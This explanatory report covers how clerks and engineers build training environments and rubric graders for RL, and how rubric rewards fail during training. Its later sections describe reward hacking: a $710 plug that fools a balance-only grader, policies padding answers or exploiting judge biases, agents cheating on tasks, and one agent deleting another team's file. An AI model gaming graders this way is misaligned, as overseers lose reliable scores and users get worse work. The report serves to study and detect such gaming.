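The claims handler can criticise a letter just by reading it, but an environment is a program that has to respond sensibly to anything the policy tries, including things no employee would do. The difficulty is clearer in work that changes records than in letter-writing, for example when an accounts clerk reconciles a company's bank account at the end of the month.

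The clerk compares the company's ledger with the bank statement and explains every difference. Suppose the ledger shows $84,310 and the bank shows $85,020, which is $710 more. There are four causes:

| Cause | Effect on the bank balance, compared with the ledger | What the clerk does |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier hasn't cashed a cheque yet | +$1,150 | Notes it and waits |
| A customer's payment is still on its way | −$2,405 | Notes it and waits |
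| Nobody recorded a bank fee | −$35 | Records it |
| A $2,000 payment appears twice in the ledger but once at the bank | +$2,000 | Asks a colleague in purchasing |

If the $2,000 payment is a duplicate, the correct ledger balance is 84,310 − 35 + 2,000 = $86,275. If it is a second, genuine payment that hasn't reached the bank, the correct balance is $84,275. The clerk can't tell which from the documents and has to ask.

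A quicker way to make the balances agree is to post a single $710 entry and label it an adjustment. Accountants call this a plug. It hides the missing fee and the possible duplicate, but a grader that only checks whether the balances match would give it full marks.

### The parts of an environment

The starting data for this task are the ledger, the bank statement, the invoices and some emails. The tools let the policy open files, post entries and write to colleagues. The rules determine what each action does. For example, a new entry should change the balance, and an entry in a closed month should fail. Simulated people answer questions. A stopping condition, such as the policy submitting its report, ends the attempt, and a grader scores it.

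The rules are easy to underestimate. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* describes AccountingBench, a 2025 test in which models worked through a year of a real software company's accounts. After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of a human accountant's, but their errors accumulated until the balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. Newer models may do better, but an environment that loads clean books for every task would give them no practice dealing with their own earlier mistakes.

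Two open-source toolkits cover these parts in different ways. The American company Prime Intellect makes Verifiers, and Meta and Hugging Face created OpenEnv.

| Part | Verifiers | OpenEnv |
|---|---|---|
| Starting data | A `TaskData` record with the prompt, files and expected answer | A `reset` function that prepares a new attempt |
| Tools | A `Toolset` | Action types that the author defines, or a list of tools on a server |
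| Rules | The code inside each tool | A `step` function that carries out each action |
| Simulated people | A `User` program | The author's own code |
| Stopping condition | Part of the `Task` | A `done` flag |
| Grader | A reward function, with a `Judge` if necessary | A `Rubric` |

Verifiers is designed for people who write Python. In the first example in Prime Intellect's *Tasksets*, the model answers addition questions and gets a reward of 1 only if its last reply is exactly the right number, so "The answer is 4" would get no reward. Another example asks an LLM judge to reply "yes" or "no" and then searches the reply for lowercase "yes", so it would fail a correct answer if the judge replied "Yes". A clerk who does not program would probably miss both problems in the code, but could spot them quickly in a list of answers and scores.

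The vocabulary also changes, so an expert who learned the old terms would have to learn new ones. Verifiers used to divide an environment into a dataset, a rubric and a harness, which is the program that runs the model. Prime Intellect's *Overview* now marks that version as deprecated. In the company's *Environment Hub*, "environment" means the way one or more agents work through a task, and the tasks, tools and rewards belong to a "taskset".

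OpenEnv separates the environment from the training software. A client sends an action to a server, which carries it out and returns a reward, the model's next observation and a `done` flag that shows whether the episode has ended. OpenEnv's maintainers recommend deciding which actions are valid, what the model may see and what counts as finished before choosing a reward (Agentic AI Foundation, *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv*, 2026). A clerk who does not program could make these three decisions, but the environment's author then has to write them in Python and package the program with Docker, which lets it run the same way on different computers.

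### A rubric in code

Hugging Face's *Rubrics* includes this grader for a programming task:

- `Sequential(` runs the checks that follow in order, and returns 0 as soon as one of them scores 0.
- `Gate(CompilesRubric(), threshold=1.0),` returns 0 unless the code compiles, which roughly means that the computer can read it as a valid program.
- `Gate(TestsPassRubric(), threshold=0.5),` returns 0 unless at least half of the tests pass.
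- `WeightedSum([TestsPassRubric(), StyleRubric()], [0.7, 0.3]),` adds 70% of the test score to 30% of a style score.
- `)` closes the list.

A program that compiles, passes 8 of 10 tests and has a style score of 0.6 gets a total score of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.74. If it passes only 4 tests, the gate reduces its total score to 0, although the weighted sum is 0.46. Removing partial credit in this way can leave a whole group of attempts with the same score.

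A clerk could follow this structure and choose the numbers. For the reconciliation, a gate could require that the original files are unchanged, and a weighted sum could give credit for each difference the policy explains. But every name in the list stands for more code, which can contain a mistake that only an expert would recognise. In the example, `StyleRubric` lowers the score of any program with two blank lines in a row, even though Python's official style guide recommends two blank lines around top-level functions.

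The rubric is also easier to write than the rest of the environment. In Hugging Face's complete example, the function that should run the submitted program is a placeholder. It treats any text containing "def " as a program that compiles and passes all three tests. An author has to replace it with a real test system, which for the clerk's task means a working copy of the accounting software.

### What the clerk knows and what the engineer knows

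*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett et al., 2026) describes a set of accounting environments that depended heavily on experts. Mercor, a recruitment company, and Ramp, a finance software company, built the environments to test models rather than train them. The 42 accounting experts had a median of 11 years' experience. They worked on ten invented companies, each shown as it stood at the end of a month. Of the 160 tasks, 61 are reconciliations.

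For each company, the team wrote a specification of every file and task, along with a "trap register" that listed every contradiction they had planted. Software generated most of the files, and experts specified and reviewed them. An average of 14 experts worked on each company, so this was far from one clerk working alone. For the bank reconciliation, the work might divide like this:

| Part | What the clerk supplies | What needs an engineer |
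|---|---|---|
| Starting data | Which exceptions occur in a real month, and which documents tend to be missing | Producing consistent files and restoring them before each attempt |
| Tools | Which programs and reports the job requires | Making them work, and making them reject invalid requests |
| Rules | Which months are closed, and which entries need approval | Updating every balance and log that an entry affects |
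| Simulated people | When to ask a colleague, what the colleague knows, and how they answer a vague question | Getting a language model to play the colleague without volunteering the answer |
| Stopping condition | When to stop searching and report a difference as unexplained | Setting time limits and handling crashes |
| Grader | Which errors are plausible, and that a plug is worse than an honest "unexplained" | Reading the ledger, the messages and the report, and combining the scores |

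An experienced clerk can contribute knowledge of when not to reach a conclusion. *OfficeTown* (2026) includes a reconciliation task with 35 starting files, some of which record that evidence is missing. The model must explain what it can and identify what evidence it would need before making an adjustment. A beginner writing such a task might well supply all the documents, which would remove the need for that judgement.

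Language models can invent some of these complications themselves. The finance brief in *Skill2Env* (2026), a system that generates environments automatically, includes an old invoice that doesn't belong in the accounts and a supplier's notice of higher rates that the contract may not allow. These traps are believable, but the brief warns the analyst about both. A real manager might just attach the files, so an experienced clerk could improve the task a good deal by deleting the two sentences that give the warnings.

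Some of what an engineer knows is equally hard for a clerk to guess. Sergio Paniego, an OpenEnv maintainer, was training a model to paint watercolours when he found that the software scored a picture zero if it took too long to render. A good painting could therefore rank below a bad one because the computer was slow. Paniego changed the software to leave pictures that took too long out of the comparison.

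Building the grader takes both domain and engineering knowledge. In the accounting test, experts wrote pass/fail criteria, and an LLM judge agreed with the majority of three experts on 97% of 1,687 decisions. But the judge saw only the model's final message. During training, a model could post the $710 plug in the ledger and describe a proper reconciliation in its message. An engineer can make the grader check the ledger too, once the clerk explains what a plug looks like there.

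### Why small details matter

Turing, a company that sells training environments, built Calendar Gym on OpenEnv to test how models manage shared calendars. The environment has more than 25 tools based on Google Calendar, and its users have different permissions. Each session has its own database, so a grader can check the final records directly.

Turing's *Evaluating Tool-Using Agents in Production-Oriented Environments with OpenEnv* (2026) reports how often models could carry out a request to let Alice use Bob's project calendar. They succeeded 89% of the time when the request included the calendar's exact identifier, but 41% when it described the calendar in ordinary language. When they failed, they picked the first calendar that seemed to match, repeated the same lookup or invented an identifier. Of 500 failed tool calls, 51% used the right tool with the wrong details and 23% used the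 wrong tool.

An engineer who tests a task will naturally use the identifier, because the software requires it. An office worker would write "Bob's project calendar". A model trained only on the engineer's version would get no practice at finding the right calendar, which seems to be the hard part. OpenEnv's maintainers describe the gap as applying to Calendar Gym's tasks generally, but Turing's figures are for this one scenario. The result comes from testing models, so it doesn't show how much training on realistic wording would improve a model.

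An office manager could answer other questions about Turing's sample code. One check passes if Alice has "writer" or "owner" access, although an owner can also change who may use the calendar. A sample reward subtracts 0.1 whenever the model creates an event, which would penalise the model for booking a meeting.

Barber and Denain's interviewees also complained about imitation software more broadly. One researcher at an AI laboratory said that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website which isn't useful". (To vibe code is to have an AI model write a program without checking it closely.) If a copy of the accounting software accepts entries in a closed month, the policy can learn that this works. A clerk would probably notice the problem within an hour, while a developer who has never closed a month might not think to test for it. Barber and Denain suggest that the makers of the original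 software are natural partners because they know its interface and unusual cases best.

### How difficult a task should be

Even a realistic task is useless for training if the policy always fails or always succeeds at it. Builders therefore measure each task's *pass rate*, the share of attempts that succeed. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

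These standards are similar but not identical. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

With a pass rate of 2% and 64 attempts, 0.98^64 is about 0.27, so the chance of seeing a success is about 73%. The same formula gives the other figures:

| Pass rate | At least one success in 8 attempts | In 64 attempts | In 128 attempts |
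|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4% | 27% | 47% |
| 1% | 8% | 47% | 72% |
| 2% | 15% | 73% | 92% |
| 3% | 22% | 86% | 98% |

More than a quarter of tasks with a 2% pass rate would therefore look impossible after 64 attempts. A second clerk can show that such a task is worth keeping by solving it blind. The table also shows that 2% is a low minimum, because with groups of eight attempts and a pass/fail reward, 85% of groups would contain no success.

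Realistic accounting tasks can easily be too hard for pass/fail rewards. Even with eight attempts at each task, no model that Benchek and colleagues tested met all of a task's criteria in a single attempt on more than 21.5% of the tasks. But the best model met 56% of the individual criteria on average, so partial credit would let a model learn from many tasks that it can't yet complete.

The right difficulty also changes during training. One interviewee suggested mixing tasks the model never solves with others it solves 5% or 30% of the time. As the model improves, some of the tasks it could not solve before become learnable, and builders may drop tasks once the pass rate reaches about 70%.

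A clerk can adjust the difficulty without changing the code. The clerk can make the reconciliation easier by naming the relevant file, or harder by adding a supplier with a similar name or removing the purchase order so that the policy has to ask the colleague in purchasing about the $2,000. If the colleague doesn't know either, the policy can only report the payment as unresolved, and the grader has to accept that.

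The clerk still needs software that runs the attempts and displays the pass rate. Under Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu's cost assumptions, a first check with eight attempts would cost $60 and would identify most tasks that are far too easy.

### Building without writing code

A simpler language can spare experts from programming. *Towards a Domain-Specific Modelling Environment for Reinforcement Learning*, by Sinani, Salma and colleagues, presents RLML, a language designed for users without technical training. The user lists every state the system can be in, the moves available from each state and the reward for each move. RLML then generates the program. In a path-finding example with six states, moving to state C from a neighbouring state earns 100 points.

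This works for small puzzles, but the reward table needs a number for every pair of states, so six states need 36 numbers. RLML's blackjack example has about 460 states and needs more than 210,000 numbers, so RLML lets users import the lists from a file. A bank statement with 20 lines, each either matched or unmatched, has more than a million states. RLML is therefore unsuitable for most office work. Its designers report no study with users.

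A language built for one field can be much more practical. *Environment Descriptions for Usability and Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, by Soemers, Samothrakis and colleagues, gives the example of Ludii, a language for describing games. In Ludii, the rule that a player may put a piece on any empty cell is written `(play (move Add (to (sites Empty))))`. Ludii's library contains more than 1,200 games, including some by designers with little or no programming experience. This is encouraging evidence that people who don't program can write precise rules, though it doesn't come from a user study.

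Ludii's users rely on engineers who had already defined pieces, moves and empty cells in the software. Bonsai's Inkling also depended on a simulator that someone else had built. Accounting may be a good candidate for a similar language because companies everywhere use double-entry bookkeeping. An office's exceptions to standard practice would be harder to include because its rules are partly habit, whereas a game's designer can write down all the rules.

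Experts would have even less to do if software recorded them at work. The clerk would do the month-end reconciliation as usual, and the software would save the starting files, the actions and the final ledger. There is little evidence for this approach. Barber and Denain mention that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, can use its users' data to build training tasks, but that doesn't show whether recording would work for accountants.

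A recording also shows only what the clerk did. It can supply the starting data and a correct answer, but it can't show what would have happened if the clerk had deleted the second $2,000 payment or asked the wrong colleague. The policy will try such things, so someone has to build the environment's responses to them. The company would also have to permit the recording, and customers' names would probably have to be removed.

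Forms are a compromise between recordings and programming. A form could ask the clerk for the files, the planted errors, the people the policy can consult and the correct result. The answers would fill in a template that an engineer had built. The form should also ask what must not happen. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (Arora, Nigam and colleagues, 2026), which describes a platform at Uber for building environments, reports that when the reward depended only on the outcome, about 40% of the attempts it reinforced had misrepresented a constraint.

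The Uber team plans to add a drag-and-drop builder for domain experts, but has not reported testing one with users. However, experts have used forms to review tasks. For *FinBalance* (2026), two finance professionals read a one-paragraph briefing and then checked 75 accounting records, each laid out in the same seven sections. A certified accountant separately reviewed more. This suggests that experts need little preparation to check a well-organised task, but checking a task is easier than writing one. A form also limits its users to the options its designer thought of, so it might let an expert specify that an invoice is missing but not that the only person with the necessary information is away.

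Coding agents could remove that limit because a clerk can describe any situation to them in ordinary language. skills.sh's *RL Env From Description* (2026) gives a coding agent instructions for turning such a description into a program for Verifiers, OpenEnv or two other toolkits. According to SkillsMP's *rl-env-from-description*, the agent first interviews the user to clarify what they want. Nobody seems to have tested this with domain experts.

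The closest tests did not involve domain experts. *AgentMercury* (2026) had models turn 30 synthetic business briefs into complete environment specifications and checked whether the results worked as software. Giving the models explicit construction instructions did not consistently help. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra, 2026), a model wrote the code that decides what a simulated robot or game character can observe and the code for its reward. Improving both together worked on all five tasks, while improving only one of the two failed badly on at least one task. The system needed a working simulator and a measure of success before it could start, and a coding agent would have to build both for an expert who does not program.

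Jaswal and colleagues' result suggests that the interview should cover what information the policy can access as well as how to score it. A clerk who describes only the correct report may not realise that the policy can't open the purchasing department's emails.

Checking the program is a bigger problem for the clerk than getting one. Soemers and colleagues cite an experiment in which a language model wrote environments from descriptions, but an expert still had to read the code to find mistakes. A clerk can't do that, but can use the environment as the policy would. The clerk could post an entry and see whether the balance changes, try to use a closed month, and then submit several reports of different quality:

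| What the clerk submits | Score it should receive |
|---|---|
| All four causes, the fee recorded and the $2,000 settled after asking purchasing | Highest |
| The fee recorded, but the $2,000 reported as unexplained | Middle |
| The fee recorded and the second $2,000 payment deleted without asking | Low |
| A $710 plug | Lowest |

This test would expose an error that is hard to find in the code. If the payment was a duplicate, deleting it without asking produces the same ledger as asking first. A grader that checks only the ledger would give both submissions the same score, so training would not favour asking.

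The coding agent could make the grader check the policy's messages, but the policy might then learn to send a message and ignore the reply. It would be better to make a second version of the task, with the same documents, in which purchasing explains that both payments are genuine. A policy that always deletes the second payment would then get one of the two versions wrong. The clerk can ask for the second version in a sentence, without knowing how the program works.

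## Do expert-written rewards hold up during training?

The clerk's test reports and the handler's graded letters all exist before training begins. A rubric can rank them all correctly and still fail, because training changes what the policy writes. If one letter in 500 exploits a flaw in the rubric, a handler who reads 50 letters has only about a 10% chance of seeing one before training makes such letters common.

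### Why errors at the top matter most

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, worked out which grading errors do the most damage. They considered training that raises the reward while a penalty of strength β keeps the policy close to its starting point. In the ideal case, the trained policy writes each response with a probability proportional to:

(original probability) × e^(r/β)

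Here r is the response's reward, and a smaller β means stronger pressure to raise it. Suppose the rewards for one prompt are spread evenly from 0 to 1. With β = 0.2, the highest-reward tenth of responses make up about 40% of the trained policy's output, and the lowest tenth make up 0.4%. With β = 0.05, the highest tenth make up 86%. The trained policy's output therefore depends almost entirely on how the grader ranks the responses it scores highest.

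Their formula also gives the chance that a response from the trained policy is better than one from the original policy. With β = 0.05, the results are:

| Grader | Trained policy's response is better |
|---|---|
| Ranks every response correctly | 95% |
| Reverses the order of the worst half | 95% |
| Reverses the order of the best half | 55% |

Without any training, the figure would be 50%. The last two graders both get half the responses in the wrong order, but one does no noticeable harm and the other removes nearly all the benefit. The calculation shows where errors matter, but not which errors a judge will make. It also assumes that equally good responses get equal rewards, whereas real judges also react to things like length.

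Zhang and colleagues then tried to improve rubrics at the top of the range. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt, compared two strong answers and added criteria that separated them. For a patient with serious symptoms, two excellent answers tied until it added that the answer should call for urgent imaging. The researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter model with each version of the rubrics. These are the results for medical questions:

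| Rubric | Wins against a stronger model of the same size | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Revised after comparing two good answers | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| Revised after comparing two excellent answers | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Revised after four comparisons of varied, excellent answers | 34.4% | 0.351 |

In longer runs, policies trained on the first draft or on a single comparison peaked early and then quickly got worse. More comparisons delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and picked the winners, so the win rates don't show that experts would agree with its choices. The HealthBench scores are better evidence, since physicians wrote that benchmark's criteria.

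An expert could use the same method. The finance manager who compared a careless memo with a good one ended up with criteria that another careless memo also met. Comparing the two highest-scoring memos would have exposed that problem sooner.

### When the score rises and the answers get worse

Researchers often look for over-optimisation by having a stronger model grade the same answers as the training judge. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this every 20 steps while training an eight-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the stronger one. On a difficult part of HealthBench, both scores rose at first. Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. Stricter grading by Claude could explain why its scores were lower, but not why they fell while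 GPT-4o-mini's rose.

Expert-written rewards can fail during training because the judge applying them is weak. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) had three leading models check the criteria for which the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, had just started giving credit. All three rejected 39% of this new credit early in the medical training run and 65% by the end. With a stronger training judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges mistakenly gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied the required claim without stating it, or was only on the right general topic.

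A stronger judge can't make up for what the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the three leading models chose the trained policy's answers for 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but chose the untrained policy's answers for 78.4% when they didn't. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but they were also longer, less relevant and less accurate. It is much easier to list what a good answer contains than every way it could go wrong, and about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, while less than 9% went to checking facts or penalising unwanted content.

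Adding up the points can hide a serious fault, as with HealthBench's scoring formula. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics and tested it on two sets of HealthBench criteria. Its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the criteria written for each conversation, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

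The researchers could see the problem before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recalculated the rewards. Naming a specific item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A claims handler could run this test on a few letters before paying for training.

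To counter this, they grouped related criteria and gave points only if an answer met every criterion in the group and avoided a named failure, such as delaying urgent care. The physicians' score then fell to 36.8 instead of 26.0. Yang and colleagues instead left out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no shortcut earned points every time. With about half left out, Claude's average score late in training was 2 points higher on medical questions and 7 points higher on science questions. Both methods reduced the damage but did not eliminate it.

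These three studies trained mainly on rubrics from RubricHub, a collection that language models generated, so experts' rubrics might hold up better. Mahmoud and colleagues found that 22.5% of the weight in HealthBench's physician-written criteria went to checking facts or penalising unwanted content, compared with 8.6% in the rubrics they trained on.

### Training on criteria from experts

In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on criteria that experts had curated. The run demonstrated their open-source software for grading with rubrics, also called Autorubric. It used 402 prompts with complicated instructions and an average of 7.4 yes-or-no criteria each. They trained the model on four-fifths of the prompts and kept 81 for validation. Gemini 3 Flash judged each criterion separately, at a total cost of about $12.

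The mean training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the prompts to 0.825 in the third, then fell in the fourth and fifth. The training score keeps rising during over-optimisation, so this fall probably had another cause, such as unstable training.

On the validation prompts, the best of ten saved versions scored 0.795, up from 0.756 before training. Picking the best version on those same prompts somewhat inflates the gain. When the researchers generated new answers from the original and trained models and had GPT-5.4-mini grade them, the gain shrank to 0.023, which could easily be due to chance. Because both the answers and the judge changed, this check can't show whether the policy had learned Gemini's preferences. The trained policy's answers were a third shorter than before, so it hadn't padded them. The largest gains were on style, phrasing and format, while the policy still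 failed some criteria about content and facts.

### What experts thought of the results

The best evidence that training on rubrics can satisfy experts comes from medicine. In *ResidencyRL*, Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash in simulated consultations, using a rubric that covered diagnosis, treatment, communication and record-keeping and penalized dangerous errors. Board-certified clinicians compared the trained and untrained models on 97 cases without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained model in 87.6% of cases overall, and in 75.3% for the appropriateness of its treatment plan.

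Other studies found smaller gains. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), three professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the untrained model's in 70.5% of comparisons. Experts in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) preferred the trained model's research plans 70% of the time, but their average rating rose only from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) compared two trained models on 30 pairs of research reports. The model trained with the paper's new rubrics won 12, lost 8 and tied 10.

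The Vanguard team used other language models to check its search model. Bansal and colleagues had two judges score the final answers without the rubric, and both rated the rubric-trained policies slightly higher.

These results look much better than the medical failures above, perhaps partly because of the subject matter. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two AI judges without a rubric almost always preferred the trained model's creative writing but preferred the untrained model's medical answers. ResidencyRL succeeded in medicine, but with a much stronger model and explicit penalties for dangerous errors.

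The human comparisons also used finished models. A policy can end training better than it started but worse than it was 200 steps earlier, and raters would have to judge it repeatedly during training to detect that.

### Revising one criterion

Suppose the claims handler gives 2 points to any letter that cites the clause the decision rests on. If the model cites one clause per letter and picks the right one 60% of the time, it earns 1.2 points on average. A letter that lists all ten clauses about water damage always includes the right one and earns 2 points, so training favours these lists.

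The handler reads some recent letters, notices the irrelevant citations and adds a condition that the letter must not cite clauses that don't apply. This stops the lists of clauses, but no condition covers what the letter says about a clause, and some letters now say that the clause on burst pipes also covers slow leaks. The handler adds another condition, that the letter must describe the clause correctly. The model can meet this condition by copying the clause word for word, without explaining what it means for the customer's kitchen floor.

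| Letter | Original criterion | After the first revision | After the second revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites the right clause and explains what it means for the floor | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Lists all ten clauses | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Cites the right clause but says it covers slow leaks | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Copies the right clause without explaining it | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The copied clause still earns as much as the good letter, so the handler isn't finished. Each revision also requires choosing whether to put the conditions in one criterion or several. With one long criterion, the judge may give credit for meeting only some of the conditions, as Mahmoud and colleagues found. With separate criteria, a letter can fail one and still earn points for the others. It would be safer for the judge to check each condition separately and for the software to award the 2 points only if the letter meets them all.

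The handler may not have long to notice a new weakness. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judge a known bias, such as scoring answers higher for using certain words or praising themselves. In six of eight set-ups, the policy learned to exploit the bias, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. It started sooner when good early answers already tended to have the feature that the judge over-rewarded. Good letters usually cite the contract, so the policy would probably find the shortcut of excessive citation early. One way to schedule the revisions is Ye and Benton's loop, in which an expert critiques the latest outputs before training continues.

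### How often current models cheat

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one example, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using.

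The low rates show that a model can be capable without cheating often. But the tests cover finished agents, so they don't show how often those models exploited their rewards during training. They also wouldn't detect most of the problems in this section, such as a letter that lists ten clauses, because few people would call that kind of bad work cheating.

### What an expert needs to see

To catch such problems, the handler needs to see the highest-scoring letters, the verdict on each criterion, what has changed since the last check, and the letters on which the judge and the handler disagree. Existing tools provide parts of this, mostly for researchers and engineers:

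| What the expert needs to see | Closest existing tool or method |
|---|---|
| Highest-scoring rollouts | Wang and colleagues' detection agent examines them |
| Score for each criterion | Autorubric gives a verdict and a reason for each one |
| Changes between checkpoints (saved versions of the policy) | Mahmoud and colleagues track newly credited criteria, and the detection agent compares early and late outputs |
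| Disagreements between judge and expert | Autorubric measures how well its judges match human grades |

Autorubric is mainly for people who write Python, although its developers say users can now run it through an AI agent without writing code. Rao and Callison-Burch tested its judges on chemistry exam answers that people had already graded. After seeing five examples, the judges matched about 81% of the human graders' decisions. This doesn't show whether a chemist reading the judges' verdicts would find a fault in the rubric. The researchers also warn that a judge's stated reasons may not be what led to its verdict.

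Wang and colleagues' detection agent reads the training logs, looks for a shortcut that has become more common, and estimates when it started. Across the six runs in which the policy exploited a bias, the best version's estimates were off by an average of 20 steps. Two simpler monitors, which read outputs one at a time, missed the problem in three of the six runs. But each run had only one planted bias, and real training may produce several shortcuts at once. Five of the researchers checked the reference start times by hand, so the study doesn't show whether domain experts could find the faults.

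Government bodies have similar tools for finding cheating in tests of AI agents. The American standards institute NIST had people confirm each case its tool found. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) checked its monitor against examples people had identified. Both warn that their tools can miss cases.

A list of the highest-scoring letters becomes less useful as training goes on. Late in Yang and colleagues' medical run, the average training reward was 98%, so nearly every answer was near the top. Letters that have just started to earn credit for a particular criterion would be more useful to the handler. The handler should also see some low-scoring letters, because good letters that the judge has marked down won't appear among the highest scores.

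The display should show whether the judge errs toward leniency or strictness. Abdoli and colleagues found that four of their five AI judges were more lenient than the experts, by about 2 to 7 percentage points on average. A judge that is lenient only about irrelevant citations will train the policy to add them.

### Who should do the checking

Experts are useful because the most harmful answers can look professional. An engineer might think an 11,000-character answer about a baby's fever is thorough, but a nurse would notice that the advice on when to seek urgent care was buried. Experts can also tell whether a change is an improvement. A rise in citations, for example, could mean that the letters have become more precise or that the model has started listing clauses.

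The case for engineers is that they can catch shortcuts visible only across thousands of outputs. If every letter begins with the same tidy summary, each one may still look fine to the handler. Engineers can count such patterns, compare checkpoints and find software faults. They can also calculate warning signs without an expert's help. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much the policy's writing changed when the rubric was in its prompt. In all four main runs, this difference was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the leading models' scores. An engineer could use this to decide when to stop training, but not to find out what had gone wrong.

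Criteria drift may lead experts to accept padding, and engineers may rely too much on other models to judge the content. Those models can share the training judge's biases, including one toward AI-written text. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a judge from the same family as the training judge measured a smaller decline than an unrelated judge did.

It is probably best for engineers to find what has changed and for experts to judge which version is better without knowing which is newer. For example, an engineer could report that the average letter now cites six clauses instead of one, but it would take the handler to tell that five of them are irrelevant.
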